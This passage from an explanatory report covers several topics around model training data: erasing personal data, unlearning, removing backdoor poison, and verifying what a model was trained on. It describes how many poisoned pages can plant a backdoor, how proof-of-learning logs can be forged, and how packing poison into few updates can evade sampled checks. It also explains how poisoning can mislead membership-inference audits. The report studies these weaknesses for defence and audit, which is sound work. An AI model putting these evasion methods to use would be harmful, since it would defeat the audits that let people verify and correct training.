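LAION could not make those owners act. In its 2024 announcement, it was still urging laboratories to stop using the old version. LAION had distributed only links, so anyone who had downloaded the images still had them after the links were gone. PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* quotes Stanford's advice that people who had built training sets from LAION-5B should delete them or get help cleaning them. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes one such set, LAION-Aesthetics, as still widely used for training,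 but does not say whether people are using cleaned copies.

It was unclear who was responsible for removing personal data from LAION-5B. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), someone who found their own medical records through the dataset asked for them to be removed, and one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Deleting the link from the dataset would have kept the records out of later downloads, but only the website could take down the original.

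### Can a trained model forget?

Erasing Maria's conversation from the store does not change a model that has already trained on it. The developer may also still have legal duties, because the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous.

Machine unlearning is meant to change a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. Hohensinner and colleagues, who reviewed research up to March 2025, found no general way to do this for language models. Apparent success can also be superficial. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the models were compressed by storing each weight in four bits, a common way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%,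 which shows that much of the knowledge had still been in the weights.

Retraining without the data is more dependable if the developer knows exactly what to leave out. The retrained model could still produce Maria's phone number, which might also appear on a web page, but her conversation can no longer be the cause.

Poison is harder to remove because developers rarely know whether they have found all of it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) studied this problem in small image classifiers. Retraining without the known poison repaired only 41% of the damage on average, because the remaining poison taught the new model the same trigger. The paper's unlearning method, which weakens the parts of the model most closely tied to the known poison, repaired 94%. It can do better than retraining because weakening the model's response to a trigger also reduces the effect of poisoned examples that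 nobody has found. Whether this works as well in large language models is unknown.

Retraining may still succeed if too few poisoned pages remain to create a backdoor. If the invented store held 250 poisoned pages and the developer found 150, the other 100 would probably be too few, based on Souly and colleagues' results. If it held 1,000 and the developer found 700, the remaining 300 would probably be enough to create a backdoor.

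How much training the developer has to repeat depends on when the model read the bad data. Poison in a fine-tuning set is relatively cheap to deal with, because the developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before fine-tuning. For pre-training data, the developer can restart from the last saved copy that had not yet read any of it. If a model read Maria's conversation once, at a random point, this would on average mean repeating about half the run. But if n poisoned pages are scattered at random, the model reads the first one, on average, after this share of the run:

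1 / (n + 1)

For 250 pages that is 0.4%, so the developer would have to repeat almost everything.

No developer would repeat half a pre-training run for each erasure request. A more realistic approach is to leave the data out of the next model, retire the old model on a fixed date and filter its answers until then. But a filter that blocks someone's phone number still has to store the number or something derived from it.

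None of these repairs changes a model that people have already downloaded. When LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that the company Runway had just taken down an older version of Stable Diffusion, eight months after the original findings. The takedown prevented new downloads from that page, but people who already had the model could keep using and sharing it.

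## Can a developer prove what a model was trained on without showing the data?

If the developer tells Maria that it trained its next model without her conversation, she has to take its word for it. A signed snapshot shows what the store contained, but the training program could have read an older version, or an extra folder that no manifest lists. Maria, a regulator or a publisher would need evidence about the training run itself. The developer can't let them inspect the training data, because that would expose everyone else's conversations and the licensed archive.

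### Committing to data without revealing it

Most solutions start with a commitment, a short fingerprint that locks in a large piece of data (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). After publishing the commitment, the developer cannot change the data without being caught. The developer can later "open" the commitment at chosen places to show what data was there.

A plain hash would let someone recover Maria's phone number by guessing, as with the Merkle proofs described earlier. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a computer that tried 10 million a second would need less than 17 minutes. The developer therefore adds a long, secret random value, r, and publishes:

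commitment = hash(r + record)

The developer opens the commitment by revealing r and the record, so anyone can repeat the calculation. Each record needs its own r. If all 100 million documents shared one, opening a single document would let anyone test guesses about the others.

A Merkle tree can combine these commitments into one for the whole store. Linking that commitment to a finished model is harder.

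### Re-running parts of the training

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a training log that someone else can check. They mainly wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it. Every k steps, the trainer saves the model's weights, and the log also records the settings and which data each step used. A checker starts from one of the saved models, repeats the next k steps, and accepts the result if:

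distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

W is the next saved set of weights and W′ is the checker's version. The two rarely match exactly because of small numerical differences between computers, so the checker allows a tolerance, δ. The tolerance should be larger than these differences but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models.

The checker has to see the data and weights for every stretch of training it reruns. This might work for an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but not for the public. Storage is also a problem, since each saved copy of a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

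Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as honest training, because it is hard to run training backwards from a finished model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to forge a log without running training backwards. In one attack, the forger trains a new model for a few steps, then adjusts the last batch of data until a single step brings the weights to within δ of the finished model's. The adjustment can be slow and sometimes fails. In a better attack, the forger invents a series of saved models, each already within δ of the next, and then only needs data that barely moves the model. In most of their tests, the forged logs took less work to make than honest ones and gave smaller errors when re-run.

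A prior commitment to the data would stop a thief from forging the log with adjusted examples, because those examples would not match the commitment. But a dishonest developer could forge the log first and then commit to the adjusted examples. The attack relies on tiny changes to the data, which are easier to make in images than in text, so it would need adapting for a language model.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described further attacks, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a forgery-resistant version of proof-of-learning as future work.

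The tolerance also leaves it unclear which data the trainer used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different sets of weights may fall within the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a developer could use such a log to deny having trained on a record. The log might show that the model could have come from other data, but Maria wants to know whether it actually came from that data.

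### Random checks in SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines re-running parts of training with commitments. A scientist posts a plan that fixes the dataset, the model's design and the training settings. During training, the scientist commits to the saved models from each pass over the data. The checker then picks ten random stretches of 50 training steps and repeats them on the agreed data.

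If a share s of the run is fake and the checker repeats k stretches, the chance that the run passes is at most about:

(1 − s)^k

By the formula, a run that is 10% fake has a 35% chance of passing ten checks. In the tests, SciCheck accepted 31% to 47% of such runs, depending on the type of model. The formula predicts that 29 checks would catch at least 95% of them. SciCheck rejected every run in which the scientist had secretly changed labels or tampered with the updates throughout, because any stretch the checker picked would fail. But if someone tampered with only one stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, the chance of catching it would be 1.5% to 12%.

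The scientist could also avoid the checks by committing to an honest run and handing over a different model. Nguyen and colleagues say that a full version should confirm that the stretches of the run join up and end at the submitted model. They did not test logs forged to pass re-running, such as those made by Zhang and colleagues.

The models had at most 500,000 parameters, and checking one took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining it. The checker used most of that computation to train a reference model for comparison. Repeating the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds and worked about as well on its own as the full system, so a version that needs much less computation may be possible.

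### Showing that data was not used

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, save the whole model less often. After each update, their program multiplies the weights by a fixed, narrow matrix, hashes the much smaller result, and records it in a signed chain with fingerprints of the data. They prove that changing only a few weights would almost certainly change the result of the multiplication. A random draw then determines whether to repeat the update, which happened 1% of the time in their tests.

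If m updates used undeclared data, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99^m

Repeating a random 1% of training updates would give a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents spread across 250 separate updates. If an attacker packed them into ten updates, the chance would fall to about 10%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount of undeclared data large enough for meaningful poisoning, but they spread that data evenly through training. An attacker who packs documents together may need more of them, since Souly and colleagues found that backdoors needed more poisoned examples when many shared a batch. Repeating 10% of updates would raise the chance of catching at least one of the ten bad updates to 65%, but would slow training further.

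The chain contains a fingerprint of every passage of a set length, so a checker can look up whether a passage's fingerprint is there. If it is missing, that is evidence that the model did not train on that exact wording. The model could still have trained on a paraphrase, which would have a different fingerprint.

How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases. An outsider who has the weights can confirm that test questions were not in the training data. To check the training data as a whole, they also need the data itself and the training procedure. If the model is available only through an online service, as with the invented store's chatbot, the method allows neither check.

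Lookups can also reveal secrets. If anyone could look up any passage, an attacker could find Maria's phone number by trying her sentence with every possible number, just as with a plain hash. The developer would have to limit who can search the chain and how often.

The system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested. This fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program, though a dishonest trainer would have an incentive to do so. Their security proof instead assumes a cryptographic method of checking the program, which would be slower.

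### A history for each record

The developer could use Chen and colleagues' tracing system to find the models affected by Maria's request, and Maria could also query it herself. In a demonstration with brain scans, a participant's identifier was enough to find when the model had last trained on that person's record. The system then checked the log entries against a public commitment.

Tracing added less than 2% to training time for a small image model. For two sets of brain scans, each pass over the data took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long, partly because the system also estimated how each record affected the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can bypass the logging, so the log may be incomplete.

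### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) describes Citadel++, a system that uses such processors. It would let several hospitals train a company's model without showing their records to the company or one another.

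Each hospital encrypts its records and gives the key to a key service, which also runs in protected hardware. The service requests a signed report of the loaded program from the training computer's processor, and releases the key only if the report matches the approved program. The program then decrypts the records inside the protected area. A sandbox stops the company's training code from sending records over the network or saving them elsewhere, and added noise limits what the model updates reveal.

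The sandbox and its integrity checks added 3.6% overhead to training one transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. That figure excludes the overhead of the secure hardware, but the team reports that the full system was as efficient as similar training without confidentiality.

The same hardware could give outsiders evidence of what a model was trained on. The approved program could hash every document it reads, then sign the root of the hash tree together with a hash of the finished model. An outsider would see the signed statement and the program's code, but none of the data.

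The outsider would still have to trust the hardware. Citadel++ does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as timing that can reveal protected data. This gap is serious when the developer is the suspect, because the developer may own the computers. The processor's standard report mainly covers what was in memory at the start and can miss the operating system's core and files, so Citadel++ adds its own checks.

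### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. The developer commits to the data and weights, expresses each training step as equations, and proves that it knows hidden values that satisfy all of them. Checking the proof takes seconds at most and does not require trusting a chip maker.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that comes close to what Maria wants. It ties every fine-tuning step to a committed dataset without revealing the examples, and the proof fails if the developer swaps in an outside example or skips an update. According to Xia and colleagues, each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove on two to four large graphics processors, and less than 0.2 seconds to check. But the system covers only a small set of adjustable weights added to an existing model, so the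 proof would not show whether Maria's conversation was used to pre-train that model.

Another system in Xia and colleagues' review took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days to prove. Proving a step takes so long because the proof must account for every intermediate number. One fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fitted on one processor only because the program handled one layer at a time.

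Proving all of pre-training is not yet feasible. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image model far smaller than a modern chatbot. These proofs also reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret (*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, 2025).

Liang and colleagues avoid that computation by proving how the finished model behaves instead. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these timings cover only the main operations. The auditor could choose Maria's conversation, and an unusually low loss would suggest that the model had trained on it. The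 proof would guarantee only the loss, so deciding whether the model had trained on the conversation would still depend on membership inference.

### Judging from the model's behaviour

Membership inference can also serve as an audit when the developer refuses to help, but it can easily give wrong results. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on 7,000 real conversations between patients and doctors. They then used a standard membership test to compare those conversations with artificial ones that the model had not trained on. The test wrongly identified the artificial ones as the training data, probably because simpler text is easier for any model to predict. It also failed when the researchers paraphrased the real conversations before training, or trained one model on them and used that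 model to train another.

Huang and colleagues' method compares whole collections of text. It has the model generate many samples, then measures how closely they match the suspect dataset in meaning and word choice. The method still worked when the text had been paraphrased or when the model had learned from it through another model. It can suggest that a developer used a clinic's conversations, but not that the developer used a particular patient's. Huang and colleagues also warn that the traces it detects could help someone extract private data.

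Poisoning the training data can make membership inference give the wrong answer. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025), in *What Really is a Member?*, counted a text as a member if the training data contained something sufficiently similar, such as a text sharing seven consecutive tokens. They replaced some training texts without changing which texts counted as members. To make a member look like a non-member, they replaced a similar text with one that was just similar enough to count but left little trace of the target. To make a non-member look like a member, they added texts that fell just outside the definition but affected the model as the target would have.

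A test's AUC is the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. For a fine-tuned model with 6.9 billion parameters, poisoning cut the best test's AUC from 0.647 to 0.089, which means the test usually scored non-members above members. Hiding a member took one replacement, and making a non-member look like a member took ten. Poisoning also reversed the result of a version of the test for whole datasets.

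An author could use this attack to make an honest developer appear to have copied a novel. Mangaokar and colleagues prove that, when the replacements imitate their targets well, the better a test works on clean data, the easier it is to mislead. They tried the attack only on fine-tuning, so its effect on a large pre-training run is unknown. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, poisoning made membership inference more accurate, so an auditor cannot assume that poisoning makes a test either more or less accurate.

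### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can show | What the checker must see | Cost or scale in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Sampled steps lead from one saved model to the next | The data and saved models for those steps | Many saved copies of the model |
| SciCheck | The same, with random checks against an agreed dataset | The dataset and sampled parts of the run | 1.5–2.3 times the cost of retraining, up to 500,000 parameters |
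| Training Witnesses | Which data the updates used, and that an exact passage is absent | The weights, plus the data for a full check | Up to 19% more time, 2 billion parameters |
| Record-level tracing | Nobody changed the log after the commitment | The relevant log entries | From under 2% more time to 2.9 times as long, small models |
| Secure hardware | An approved program handled the data | The processor's signed report and the program | 3.6% for the sandbox |
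| Zero-knowledge proofs | Fine-tuning followed the stated steps on committed data | A short proof and the training procedure | About 1,000 times the cost of a step in one system, up to 13 billion parameters |
| Outside audit | The model behaves as if it had trained on certain text | The model's outputs or loss, and the suspected text | Little work for the developer, but the result can be wrong |

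For a small fine-tuning set, a developer could already combine a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. For pre-training, secure hardware or a system like Training Witnesses is more practical, but both depend on something the developer might be able to tamper with.

### A valid proof for poisoned data

None of these methods shows that the committed data was free of poison. As with signatures, pages poisoned before the developer made the commitment would pass every check. SciCheck detected changed labels only because they differed from the agreed dataset. If the bad labels had been in that dataset from the start, it would have accepted the run.

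If the data stays secret, outsiders also cannot search it for poison. The developer could prove that it ran a particular filter on every document, but some poison might have passed the filter. An auditor could ask to see a random sample, but if only a few hundred of 100 million documents were poisoned, the sample would probably include none of them.

A commitment is more useful once someone knows what to look for. If a researcher found a malicious tutorial two years later, the developer could open the commitment at that page to prove it was in the snapshot, without revealing any other document.
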